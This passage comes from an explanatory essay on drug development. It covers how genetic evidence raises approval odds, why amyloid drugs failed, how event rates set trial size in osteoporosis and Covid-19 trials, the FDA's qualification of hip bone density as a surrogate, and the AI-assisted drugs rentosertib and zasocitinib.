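Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it. In most fields, the advantage was largest in Phases II and III, as one would expect if genetics helps to predict whether a drug works.

It also depended on how sure researchers were that they had the right gene. The ratio was 3.7 for Mendelian diseases, in which a defect in a single gene causes the illness. Most genetic evidence on common diseases comes from genome-wide association studies, which compare variants across the genome in people with and without a disease. The variants linked to a disease often lie between genes, so researchers have to infer which gene they affect. The ratio was still above 2 when support came from these studies, and it was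 higher when researchers were more confident in the inferred gene.

The ratio did not clearly depend on the size of the variant's effect on the disease or on when researchers had found the association, so newer and weaker associations appear to be about as useful as the early ones. A variant with a small effect may still identify a good target, because a drug can almost completely block a protein that the variant changes only slightly. Statins, for example, affect cholesterol much more than common variants in the gene for their target do.

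The ratio was above 2 in 11 of the 17 fields, and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. Minikel and colleagues suspect that it is lower where many drugs treat symptoms. A painkiller can work in dozens of diseases without acting on their causes, so the genetics of those diseases would not point to its target. They had no direct data on which drugs treat causes, but approved targets with only a few, closely related uses had genetic support more often.

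Even when the ratio is high, most genetic findings may not lead to drugs. For type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of approved drugs. Genome-wide studies had linked 217 genes to the disease before 2020, and only one of these that lacks Mendelian evidence is the target of an approved drug. Genetic support is therefore more useful for choosing between programmes that already have a plausible drug than for deciding which of hundreds of genes to work on.

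### Do successful drugs attract genetic studies?

Researchers found most of the genetic support in this analysis after the drug programme had begun, so a drug's success may have led to the evidence. Once a drug works, geneticists have more reason to study its target, and they may find a link that nobody looked for in the targets of failed drugs.

*Human genetics as a model for target validation* answers that genome-wide studies scan every gene, whether or not a drug for it exists, and that an earlier analysis found a ratio of 1.8 using those studies alone. This removes much of the problem, but perhaps not all. Someone still has to assign each variant to a gene, and the software Minikel and colleagues used was trained on genes with known roles in disease, so it may favour well-studied genes.

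A better test is whether genetic evidence predicts later results. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that it did for Mendelian diseases. There is less evidence for common diseases, because few companies have yet started programmes in response to a genome-wide study.

Minikel and colleagues also compared different uses of the same drug. The odds of getting further in development were 82% higher for diseases where the target had genetic support. Differences in molecule quality or company skill cannot easily explain this, because both are mostly the same across one drug's uses. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that stopped early had genetic support less often than other trials. The link between genetics and success is therefore probably real, although the 2.6 estimate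 may be somewhat too high.

### Amyloid and the limits of a good target

Few targets for a common disease have stronger genetic support than amyloid beta, the protein fragment that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Rare mutations that alter its production cause Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid beta comes from, and most develop plaques by about age 40. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a variant that reduces amyloid beta production and protects against the disease.

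Yet amyloid drugs failed for about two decades. In 2010, Lilly stopped its trials of semagacestat, which blocks an enzyme that produces amyloid, after patients on the drug declined faster than those on placebo. The antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab failed in large trials in 2012. Merck's verubecestat, which blocks a different enzyme, failed in 2017 and 2018. Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, clear plaques much more thoroughly and did slow the disease. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. The benefit is small. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

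Some of the early failures fit the other Rs, since several drugs removed little plaque and some trials enrolled people who turned out to have none. Timing is probably the larger problem. Plaques start to form well over a decade before symptoms, and a protective variant acts from birth, while the trials treated people whose brains were already damaged. Genetics can identify what starts a disease without showing that removing the cause will stop it later. High cholesterol goes on damaging arteries at any age, so a PCSK9 drug can still help a 60-year-old, but Alzheimer's may not depend on amyloid in the same way once it has begun. The rare inherited form may also differ from the common one, in which case the strongest genetic evidence applies to only a few patients.

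The amyloid failures are consistent with the ratio of 2.6, because most programmes with genetic support fail too. If 7% of the programmes that enter Phase I have genetic support, and 7.9% of all programmes that enter it succeed (the industry's rate for 2011 to 2020), a ratio of 2.6 implies success rates of about 7% without support and 18.5% with it. More than four in five supported programmes would therefore fail. The amyloid drugs also all relied on a single idea, as the IGF-1R cancer drugs did.

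### More drugs from the same trials

On the same assumptions, if every programme that entered trials had genetic support, the same number of trials would produce about 2.3 times as many approvals. Perfect foresight would give about 3.4 times as many for the same trial budget. The figure of 2.3 is optimistic because it assumes that the whole ratio is causal and that companies could find enough genetically supported targets that a drug can reach.

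There seem to be plenty of genetically supported targets to try. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have taken only 1.1% of the genetically supported pairs of gene and disease into human trials. Many of the rest involve proteins that are hard to reach with a drug, or that a drug would have to activate rather than block, which is usually harder. Only 4.8% of the programmes active in trials at the end of 2022 had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those that had ended. Companies also concentrate on targets they already trust. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, cites an analysis by Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro, which found that just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024.

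Some of the delay is unavoidable. Programmes that began with a genetic finding took an average of 13 years from that finding to reach the first trial and 21 years to reach approval, and most of the evidence from genome-wide studies is recent.

AstraZeneca's experience is more direct evidence about what limits the search. The company cut its number of projects per year by about two-thirds and more than halved its screening, yet the number of drugs it could expect to get through Phase III did not fall. If a shortage of candidates had been the limit, that number should have fallen sharply. This holds even if part of the rise in its success rate to 19% was luck, since a rate of about 13% would have kept the number of successes the same.

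Better choices raise *p* but do little to reduce *c*, the cost of each test in people. PCSK9 had some of the best genetic evidence of any target, but researchers still needed a trial of more than 27,000 patients to show that blocking it prevents heart attacks.

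## Osteoporosis and Covid-19: what sets the size and length of a trial

The trial of a PCSK9 antibody needed more than 27,000 patients because few of them would have a heart attack or stroke in any one year. Researchers in such a trial learn mainly from the patients who have the event that the drug is meant to prevent. The size of the drug's effect determines how many events they need, and the frequency of the events determines how many patients they must follow and for how long. Osteoporosis drugs are very expensive to test because even untreated patients rarely break a bone in a given year. Researchers tested a vaccine and a treatment for Covid-19 within months, partly because infections and deaths were common.

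### How many events researchers need

*Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the standard formula for planning a trial that compares two groups, named after the statistician Schoenfeld. If the groups are the same size, it becomes

events needed = 4 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² ÷ (ln *HR*)²

where

- *HR* is the hazard ratio, the rate of events in patients on the drug divided by the rate in the other patients, so a drug that cuts fractures by 30% has a hazard ratio of 0.7,
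- ln is the natural logarithm,
- *z*₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm that researchers accept, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%,
- *z*₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

The 4 comes from the equal split. If a share *s* of the patients gets the drug, 1 ÷ (*s* × (1 − *s*)) replaces the 4, and this is smallest when *s* is one half.

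For a drug that cuts fractures by 30%, the formula gives 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.1272 = 247 fractures across both groups. If 1% of untreated patients have a fracture each year, then 0.7% of treated patients do, and the average rate is 0.85% a year. Researchers would therefore need 247 ÷ 0.0085, or about 29,000 patient-years. They could follow 9,700 people for three years or 5,800 for five.

The answer is very sensitive to the size of the effect.

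| Reduction in fractures | Events needed | Patient-years, if 1% of untreated patients have a fracture each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 | 8,800 |
| 30% | 247 | 29,000 |
| 20% | 631 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 2,829 | 298,000 |

Researchers need far fewer patients to detect a small effect when events are common than when they are rare. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* works through a heart failure trial that needs 1,156 deaths or hospital stays to detect a hazard ratio of about 0.85 with 80% power. About 54% of the patients would have one of these events within four years, so roughly 2,100 patients would be enough.

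The formula also quantifies the "better than the Beatles" problem, the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs. Suppose researchers compare a new osteoporosis drug with an effective one already on the market instead of with a placebo. The fracture rate in the comparison group is then 0.7% a year, and the new drug may prevent only another 15% of fractures. Researchers would need almost 1,200 fractures and about 184,000 patient-years, more than six times as many patient-years as before.

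The formula assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the trial. Royston and Parmar (2014), in *An approach to trial design and analysis*, describe an ovarian cancer trial in which the benefit was greatest at the start and gone after about four years. When an effect fades like this, waiting for more events can make it harder to detect.

### A good animal model but few new drugs

Osteoporosis weakens the bones, most often in women after menopause. More than 10 million people in the United States have it, and a quarter of patients who break a hip die within a year, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the think tank Institute for Progress. Fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive drug treatment.

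Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal model. A rat whose ovaries have been removed loses bone much as a woman does after menopause. *Preclinical Rodent Models for Human Bone Disease* (Koh, Miszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) calls this model an excellent predictor of a drug's effects on bone mass and strength in women. Before doctors prescribed bisphosphonates, the most common osteoporosis drugs, researchers used the model to show that they worked. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo) credits the model for osteoporosis drugs' Phase III success rate of 83.7%, compared with 57.8% across all diseases.

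The rat model is probably not the only reason for the high success rate. Pharmaceutical Technology quotes a similar figure of 83% from the data firm GlobalData, in an article about a copy of the approved drug denosumab. If the figure includes such copies, it is high partly because they are almost certain to work. Companies may also start an expensive trial only when they are confident in the drug.

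The model also has limits. Koh and colleagues report that current drugs prevent spine fractures well but are much less effective against others, such as hip and wrist fractures. Hip and wrist strength depends mainly on the dense outer layer of bone, but researchers have concentrated on the spongy bone inside. Merck's odanacatib had good results in animals and prevented fractures in a trial of more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis found an increased risk of stroke. The programme had lasted 12 years and cost about $1.6 billion in today's money.

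According to IFP, a Phase III trial that counts fractures typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, often runs for three to five years, and costs from $500 million to over $1 billion. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* gives a lower typical range of 5,000 to 10,000 women. The main trial of denosumab was in that range. *Relationship between bone mineral density changes with denosumab treatment and risk reduction* analysed 7,232 of its participants. Within three years, 500 of them had a fracture outside the spine, 278 on placebo and 222 on the drug, a reduction of about 20%. By the formula, a trial with 500 events has only about a 70% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

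Osteoporosis trials are expensive because they need so many patients. The cost per patient is close to the Phase III average of $53,180: a $500 million trial with 10,000 patients costs $50,000 per patient, and a $1 billion trial with 16,000 costs $62,500. Across all diseases, at $89.3 million per candidate, each Phase III success costs about $154 million. In osteoporosis, at $500 million per trial and a success rate of 83.7%, each success costs about $600 million. Good prediction before the trial offsets only a small part of the difference.

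Few companies are developing new osteoporosis drugs, and Teslo counts only two candidates in late development. The newest drug, romosozumab, won approval in 2019 after two main trials with more than 11,000 participants. The head of Entera Bio, a small company with an osteoporosis pill, told IFP that it could not afford a Phase III trial that used fractures as its endpoint.

Trial costs may not be the only reason for the shortage. Bisphosphonates are old and cheap, and doctors leave most patients who have had a fracture untreated. Romosozumab sold to fewer patients than one might expect because it is expensive, requires injections and carries a warning about heart risks. So a company might hesitate to develop a new drug even if trials were cheap. Teslo's article and the IFP case study are also not independent evidence that trial costs matter, since Teslo describes the case study as her own.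 But the shortage is hard to attribute to failed biology, because most of the drugs that reach Phase III work.

### Twelve years to qualify a bone scan

Bone mineral density is an obvious candidate for a surrogate endpoint. Doctors have measured it with a low-dose X-ray scan since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it. Every patient's scan adds information, whereas most of the information in a fracture count comes from the few patients who break a bone.

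For a measurement such as bone density, the corresponding formula is

patients per group = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*SD* ÷ difference)²

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the results among patients in the same group. Suppose a drug raises bone density by 3 percentage points more than placebo, and the standard deviation is 4 points. Researchers then need only about 28 patients per group to detect the difference. A real trial has to be larger, because the company must show that the difference is big enough to prevent fractures and must also collect safety data. IFP estimates 500 to 1,000 patients and a cost below $100 million.

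Regulators had distrusted bone density since a trial in which fluoride made bones denser but did not prevent fractures. In 2013 Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor of orthopaedic surgery, and other academics started a project called SABRE to test whether the measure was reliable for other drugs. They pooled individual patient records from earlier trials. The final set covered 52 randomised trials and more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.

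The researchers compared whole trials. For each one, they calculated how much more bone density rose with the drug than with placebo, and how much the drug reduced fractures. If bone density is a good surrogate, the trials with the largest gains in density should also show the largest reductions in fractures. The usual measure of this is *R*², the share of the variation in fracture reduction that the gains in density account for. People often cite 0.65 as the threshold for a strong surrogate. At least one measure of bone density exceeded 0.65 for spinal fractures and for fractures outside the spine. Diastolic blood pressure, which regulators accept as a surrogate for stroke, has an *R*² of only 0.58.

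The evidence is less clear for hip fractures, the most dangerous kind. IFP reports lower *R*² values for hip fractures because they are rare, whereas *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* gives 0.73. The SABRE researchers also calculated the smallest gain in density that predicts a significant fall in fractures. For hip fractures, it was 3.18% at the hip, and only drugs that had already proved effective in large trials exceeded it.

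Collecting the data took more effort than the statistical analysis. Trial records had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals, so the researchers had to find each owner and negotiate legal terms. They did this alongside their normal jobs, with about $2 million over more than a decade. A single fracture trial costs at least 250 times as much. Most of the money came from drug companies, but at times the researchers relied on small grants from sources such as the National Dairy Council. No company had much reason to pay for the work, since every competitor could use the result.

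The team had analysed the pooled data by 2018 and applied to the FDA that year. In March 2024 the FDA promised a decision within ten months, according to the American bone research society (ASBMR, 2024). The decision came on 19 December 2025, about 11 months late and 12 years after the project began. While the general ruling was pending, the FDA let Entera Bio plan a Phase III trial based on bone density.

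The FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a substitute for fractures in Phase III trials of drugs for postmenopausal women who have osteoporosis and are at risk of fracture. This will reduce the size of trials more than their length, because patients must still be followed for two years. The FDA says that fracture trials can take two to five years, so a company saves at most about three years of follow-up, even if it needs only a tenth as many patients.

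*Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) describes simulated trials with about 500 participants, in which measuring bone density generally led to the same conclusion as counting fractures. The evidence applies to average differences between groups and does not show that a woman whose bone density rises will avoid a fracture. It also comes from drugs that work in known ways. A drug that strengthens bone without making it denser, or prevents falls, may still need a fracture trial.

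Smaller trials also provide less information about harm. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who have a stroke from 1% to 1.4%. In a trial of 16,000 women, split equally, about 112 women on the drug and 80 on placebo would have a stroke, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In a trial of 1,000 women, the numbers would be about seven and five. Odanacatib might have passed a trial of that size, and doctors would have discovered the stroke risk only after prescribing the drug widely.

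If companies stayed away because of the cost of trials, more osteoporosis drugs should enter late development in the next few years. One year after the decision, it is too early to tell.

### Do quick endpoints attract research?

Cancer allows a broader test of whether long trials discourage research, because researchers can compare many types and stages of the disease. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, used a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. A trial that has to show that patients live longer takes longest in patients who would have lived longest anyway. In two prostate cancer studies published in 2011, the trial in patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years, while the trial in patients with early cancer took 18. A company funded the shorter trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute funded the longer one.

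The same pattern appears across the registry. About 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread widely, roughly 10% of whom survive five years. Only about 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Patents make long trials especially unattractive to companies, because a patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file for it before human trials begin. If the trial takes 18 years, the company has little time left to sell the drug without competition.

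Companies might also neglect early cancers because surgery often cures them, or because scientists have fewer ideas for drugs against them. To separate these explanations from the effect of trial length, Budish and colleagues compared blood cancers with other cancers. Doctors can measure the response of a blood cancer by counting cells in the blood and bone marrow, and the FDA has long accepted this as an endpoint. In the study's sample, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% for other cancers.

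Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates. After the researchers accounted for market size, the difference fell to between 59% and 78%, depending on how they measured it. Teslo describes the 112% as private investment, but the figure includes trials by all funders. The researchers did not measure money directly, and they counted small and large trials equally.

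Budish and colleagues found that blood cancers had no more trials than solid tumours among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short even without a surrogate. The gap appeared and grew as survival improved, as one would expect if the length of trials was the cause. If blood cancers were instead easier to study because doctors can take a sample at any time, they should have more trials at every survival rate. The researchers could not assign cancers to quick or slow endpoints at random, so some other difference between blood cancers and solid tumours may still contribute.

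Private companies also reacted more strongly than public funders. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. This comparison is less certain because the registry did not record the funder for around half of the trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the time to market by one year would raise research investment by 7% to 23%.

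Quick endpoints therefore let a fixed budget pay for more trials, and they also draw research away from diseases with slow endpoints. A disease can have few drug candidates because testing is slow, since companies have little reason to look for drugs they cannot afford to test.

### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Three days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of a vaccine. It consisted of messenger RNA wrapped in tiny particles of fat. This molecule carries instructions that the body's cells follow to make the spike protein from the virus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise the protein. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the Phase III trial began on 27 July. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December,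 eleven months after the sequence was published, and designing the candidate had taken about 1% of that time.

The Phase III trial had about 30,400 participants, half of whom received a placebo. The researchers planned to count 151 symptomatic cases of Covid-19, enough for a 90% chance of showing that the vaccine was more than 30% effective if its true efficacy was 60%. Infections rose so quickly that autumn that they had 196 cases by the main analysis, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were the same size, efficacy was about 1 − (11 ÷ 185) = 94%.

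The table compares this trial with the denosumab trial and with RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for Covid-19.

| Trial | Participants | Event | Events | Rate without the treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 7,232 | Fracture outside the spine | 500 | about 2.6% a year | 3 years |
| Moderna's vaccine | about 30,400 | Covid-19 with symptoms | 196 | about 5.7% a year | about 2 months after the second dose |
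| Dexamethasone in RECOVERY | 6,425 | Death | 1,592 | 25.7% in 28 days | 28 days |

Covid-19 was only about twice as frequent in the vaccine trial as fractures were in the denosumab trial. Moderna finished much sooner because it enrolled four times as many people and needed fewer cases, since its vaccine had a very large effect. Osteoporosis researchers could also shorten their trials by enrolling more women, but bone drugs take time to work, and the company would have to pay for every additional patient.

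The design took three days because researchers had done much of the work before 2020. Some had spent decades learning to make messenger RNA that the immune system tolerates and to deliver it into cells. Others had studied the spike protein of a related virus, MERS, and found two small changes that hold it in the shape the immune system needs to recognize.

Companies normally wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next. Moderna prepared and started later phases while it was still following the first volunteers, and it manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The US government took on much of the risk by committing nearly $1 billion to Moderna's development work and another $1.5 billion to buy 100 million doses.

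The eleven months ended in an emergency authorisation, and full approval came only in January 2022. A rapid trial also did not guarantee success. CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine also used messenger RNA, but it was only 48% effective in a trial of about 40,000 people, and the company withdrew it from review.

### A simple trial in 176 hospital organisations

RECOVERY tested several treatments at once on Covid-19 patients in British hospitals. One was dexamethasone, an old, cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. Doctors disagreed about whether it would help. Many guidelines advised against steroids, yet in some hospitals up to half of patients received them.

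Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) describe a trial design that required very little work from hospital staff. A doctor entered a patient's details on a website, which assigned a treatment at random. Staff filled in a single form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. The researchers took further information from routine health records. There was no placebo, and doctors and patients knew which treatment the patient was getting. All 176 participating organisations belonged to Britain's National Health Service (NHS). According to the Genetic Literacy Project, a shared medical records system and publicly employed staff made the trial easier to set up.

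Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, the RECOVERY trial assigned 11,303 patients to treatments. Of these, 2,104 received dexamethasone and 4,321 received usual care for comparison. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual care group had died. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 17% lower with the drug.

The effect depended on how ill the patients were.

| Breathing support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
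|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to use the drug in patients who were breathing without help. A small trial with many such patients could easily have missed the benefit. RECOVERY recorded 1,592 deaths in fewer than 500 patient-years of follow-up, while the osteoporosis example needs 29,000 patient-years to observe 247 fractures.

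The cost per patient was also very low, at about $500 by a commonly quoted estimate, around a hundredth of the average for a Phase III trial. The estimate probably leaves out much of the work of NHS staff, whom the government was already paying, so society as a whole saved less than this figure suggests. The benefit was large in any case. The British government estimated in March 2021 that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and about a million worldwide, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how many patients received the drug and how ill they were.

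RECOVERY was also an efficient way to reject treatments, because adding a drug to a running trial costs much less than setting up a new one. Hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not reduce deaths in the trial.

### Which parts can others repeat?

Companies can overlap the trial phases of any drug, but doing so is expensive when most candidates fail. About 6.6 candidates enter Phase II for each one that is approved. If companies started Phase III for all of them without waiting for the Phase II results, they would spend about $590 million on Phase III per approval instead of $170 million. An extra $420 million was well worth spending in a pandemic that was costing the world economy trillions. For most diseases, a company would do better to wait unless it has unusually good reasons to expect success.

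Nobody can repeat the prior research at short notice, but governments can pay for similar groundwork on other viruses. This would help most with viruses that resemble known ones. The groundwork is harder for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where researchers do not yet know which target a drug should act on to stop the disease once it has begun.

The event rate depends mostly on the disease, but researchers can raise it by choosing patients at higher risk, such as women who have recently had a fracture. Doubling the rate halves the number of patient-years they need. But doctors are reluctant to give these women a placebo when effective drugs exist. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* explains that recent osteoporosis trials have therefore compared new drugs with existing ones, which leaves a smaller difference to detect.

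Better drug design can make trials faster by producing candidates with larger effects. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate matters. The events formula only partly supports her. A trial of a drug that halves fractures needs fewer than a third as many patient-years as a trial of one that cuts them by 30%, so a company could run a much smaller trial or finish the same one sooner. However, if a drug is only more certain to produce the same 30% reduction, its trial needs the same number of events. Even a very effective drug must be tested in enough patients, for long enough, to reveal rare or delayed harm.

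RECOVERY's simple protocol is probably the easiest part to copy, at least for drugs whose safety doctors already understand. The trial didn't need a placebo because it measured deaths, and expectations can't affect whether a death is recorded. In a trial of a painkiller or an antidepressant, patients who knew they were getting the drug might report feeling better just because they expected to. Countries without shared medical records would also have to spend more to follow patients, and a company testing a new molecule would need to record side effects in more detail.

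Hip fractures would suit this approach fairly well, since nearly every patient goes to hospital and appears in its records. Many spinal fractures cause no clear symptoms, so researchers would still need X-rays to find them. If a simpler protocol cut the cost per patient from $50,000 to $5,000, which is still ten times the estimate for RECOVERY, a trial of 10,000 women would cost $50 million. That is less than the $100 million ceiling IFP gives for a trial based on bone density. The larger trial would also provide more data on fractures and strokes, though it would still take three to five years.

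## Rentosertib and zasocitinib: two computer-assisted drugs in late trials

A simpler trial protocol speeds up testing in people, which is the slow part of drug development. AI companies have mostly worked on choosing targets and designing molecules, which come earlier and are already faster. Two of the most advanced drugs from this work are rentosertib, for a fatal lung disease, and zasocitinib, for the skin disease psoriasis. Rentosertib entered Phase III in September 2026. Zasocitinib has succeeded in Phase III, and the FDA is due to decide on it in March 2027.

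### How software chose TNIK

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, or IPF, gradually scars the lungs until they fail. Untreated patients survive for a median of two to three years, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). The two main drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse it.

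The company Insilico Medicine began looking for a new target around August 2019. Its program PandaOmics combined data on gene activity in patients' lung tissue, maps of protein interactions, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. It scored genes by several methods and merged the scores into a ranked list. The researchers restricted the list to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group, and kept only those that were new to the disease and that a small molecule could block. TNIK ranked first among the remaining kinases.

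Ren and colleagues had tested the software with what they call a time machine test. They trained it on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could predict the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. A good result shows that the software can anticipate the industry's interests, but it is only weak evidence that a highly ranked target will help patients, because most of the targets companies take up do not lead to a drug.

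Cancer researchers had already made molecules that block TNIK and published crystal structures showing how two of them fit into the protein. One of the earlier molecules had prevented a change in lung cancer cells that resembles a step in scarring. But nobody had tried to treat IPF by blocking TNIK.

### From 79 molecules to one

Insilico then used a second program, Chemistry42, to design a molecule. The researchers chose a pocket in TNIK that is a standard binding site for kinase drugs and specified some of the contacts the molecule should make there. About 30 generative models proposed structures in parallel. Other models scored the proposals, and the generative models used the scores to improve the next ones.

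The company's first molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast, they interfered with enzymes that process other drugs, and they dissolved poorly. The team corrected these faults over further rounds of design and testing. It made 79 molecules and chose the 55th, according to Insilico Medicine's *First Generative AI Drug Begins Phase II Trials with Patients* (2023). The company selected its candidate by February 2021, 18 months after the project began.

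This was typical for Insilico, by the company's own figures. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* reports an average of 13 months and about 70 molecules per candidate. Insilico puts the usual industry time at two and a half to four years.

The early work on rentosertib cost about $2 million, while Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the whole preclinical stage costs an average of $11.8 million per candidate. If every company could do all its preclinical work for $2 million per candidate, the cost per approved drug would fall by 30%, from about $620 million to $440 million, excluding the cost of capital. The real saving would be smaller, because the $2 million probably leaves out some of the animal safety tests and the cost of developing the software.

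Researchers tested rentosertib in mice whose lungs they had scarred with bleomycin, a cancer drug. After two weeks of treatment, the lowest dose had reduced the scarred area by more than 50% compared with untreated mice, and higher doses had reduced it by more than 75%. But nintedanib, an existing drug that only slows the disease in patients, worked about as well in the same experiment. The mouse results therefore gave little reason to expect rentosertib to do better than existing drugs.

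### Twelve weeks in 71 patients

Eight healthy volunteers in Australia became the first people to receive rentosertib when they took a tiny dose in November 2021. Phase I trials in New Zealand and China followed and found no serious safety problems. In June 2023 Insilico began a Phase IIa trial, a small, early form of Phase II, at 22 sites in China.

In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups. Three groups of 18 took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and 17 patients took a placebo. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting the drug. About half of the patients also took nintedanib or pirfenidone. The main purpose was to test safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

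The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL over 12 weeks in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval +10.9 to +185.9 mL) and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group (−116.1 to +75.6 mL).

The difference between the groups is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range of about −10 to 250 mL, which narrowly includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three dose groups. Patients who took 30 mg twice a day got the same total amount of the drug as those who took 60 mg once a day, but improved less on average. Either the timing of the doses matters or luck contributed to the best result.

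A single odd measurement can change the average considerably in groups this small. In two patients, one of them on placebo, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. An error of 600 mL in one patient changes the average of a group of 17 by about 35 mL, almost a third of the apparent benefit. Insilico repeated the analysis without these two patients. In another analysis, it estimated missing measurements by assuming that patients with missing results did not differ systematically from similar patients who had stayed in the trial. That assumption would fail if patients dropped out because they were getting worse.

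Side effects were about as common with rentosertib as with placebo, and most were mild or moderate. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from the lead hospital, PUMCH, reports diarrhoea in 14.8% of patients and liver abnormalities in the same share, which would be eight of the 54 people who took the drug. Insilico Medicine says all side effects went away once patients stopped treatment. Liver problems could still matter, because people with IPF would have to take the drug for the rest of their lives.

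The researchers also found that blood levels of a collagen-related protein fell most in the 60 mg group, and that patients with larger falls tended to gain more lung capacity. We would expect this if the drug reduces scarring. However, the analysis was exploratory, and when researchers measure many proteins in a few dozen people, some proteins will correlate with lung capacity by chance.

Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Pamufetinib, a drug for a related group of scarring lung diseases, reduced the loss of lung capacity until week 10, as in an earlier trial, but the trend reversed after week 16, and patients ended up with lower lung capacity than the control group (HCPLive, 2026). Bexotegrast, an IPF drug, also reduced the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week trial, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Pliant Therapeutics later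 stopped developing it for IPF because a larger trial suggested that the risks outweighed the benefits (Clinical Trials Arena).

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial, which is to enrol 320 people. The confidence intervals from Phase IIa imply that changes in lung capacity had a standard deviation of about 190 mL. By the formula used earlier for bone density, a trial needs about 40 patients per group, more than twice as many as in Phase IIa, for an 80% chance of detecting the 119 mL difference seen in Phase IIa. With 160 patients per group, the Phase III trial would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 60 mL, so it should find the benefit even if the true effect is only half as large as it appeared in Phase IIa, provided that the effect lasts.

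### Zasocitinib: a new molecule for a known target

In psoriasis, an overactive immune system causes red, scaly patches on the skin. TYK2, an enzyme in immune cells, passes on some of the signals behind the disease, and people who inherit a less active form of it are less likely to develop psoriasis. Bristol Myers Squibb was already testing a TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, while the biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics was developing its own. Nimbus therefore did not need software to identify TYK2 as a target.

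The hard part was blocking TYK2 without blocking its close relatives, the JAK enzymes, which the body needs to make blood cells and fight infections. *TYK2 inhibition reduces type 3 immunity and modifies disease progression* describes an earlier Nimbus compound that blocked the active site of TYK2 and also blocked JAK1 at about 220 times the concentration. Zasocitinib attaches to a different part of TYK2, and *Advancing therapeutic frontiers* reports that it binds TYK2 over 1.3 million times more tightly than JAK1. The two ratios come from different kinds of measurement, so they aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is clearly very large.

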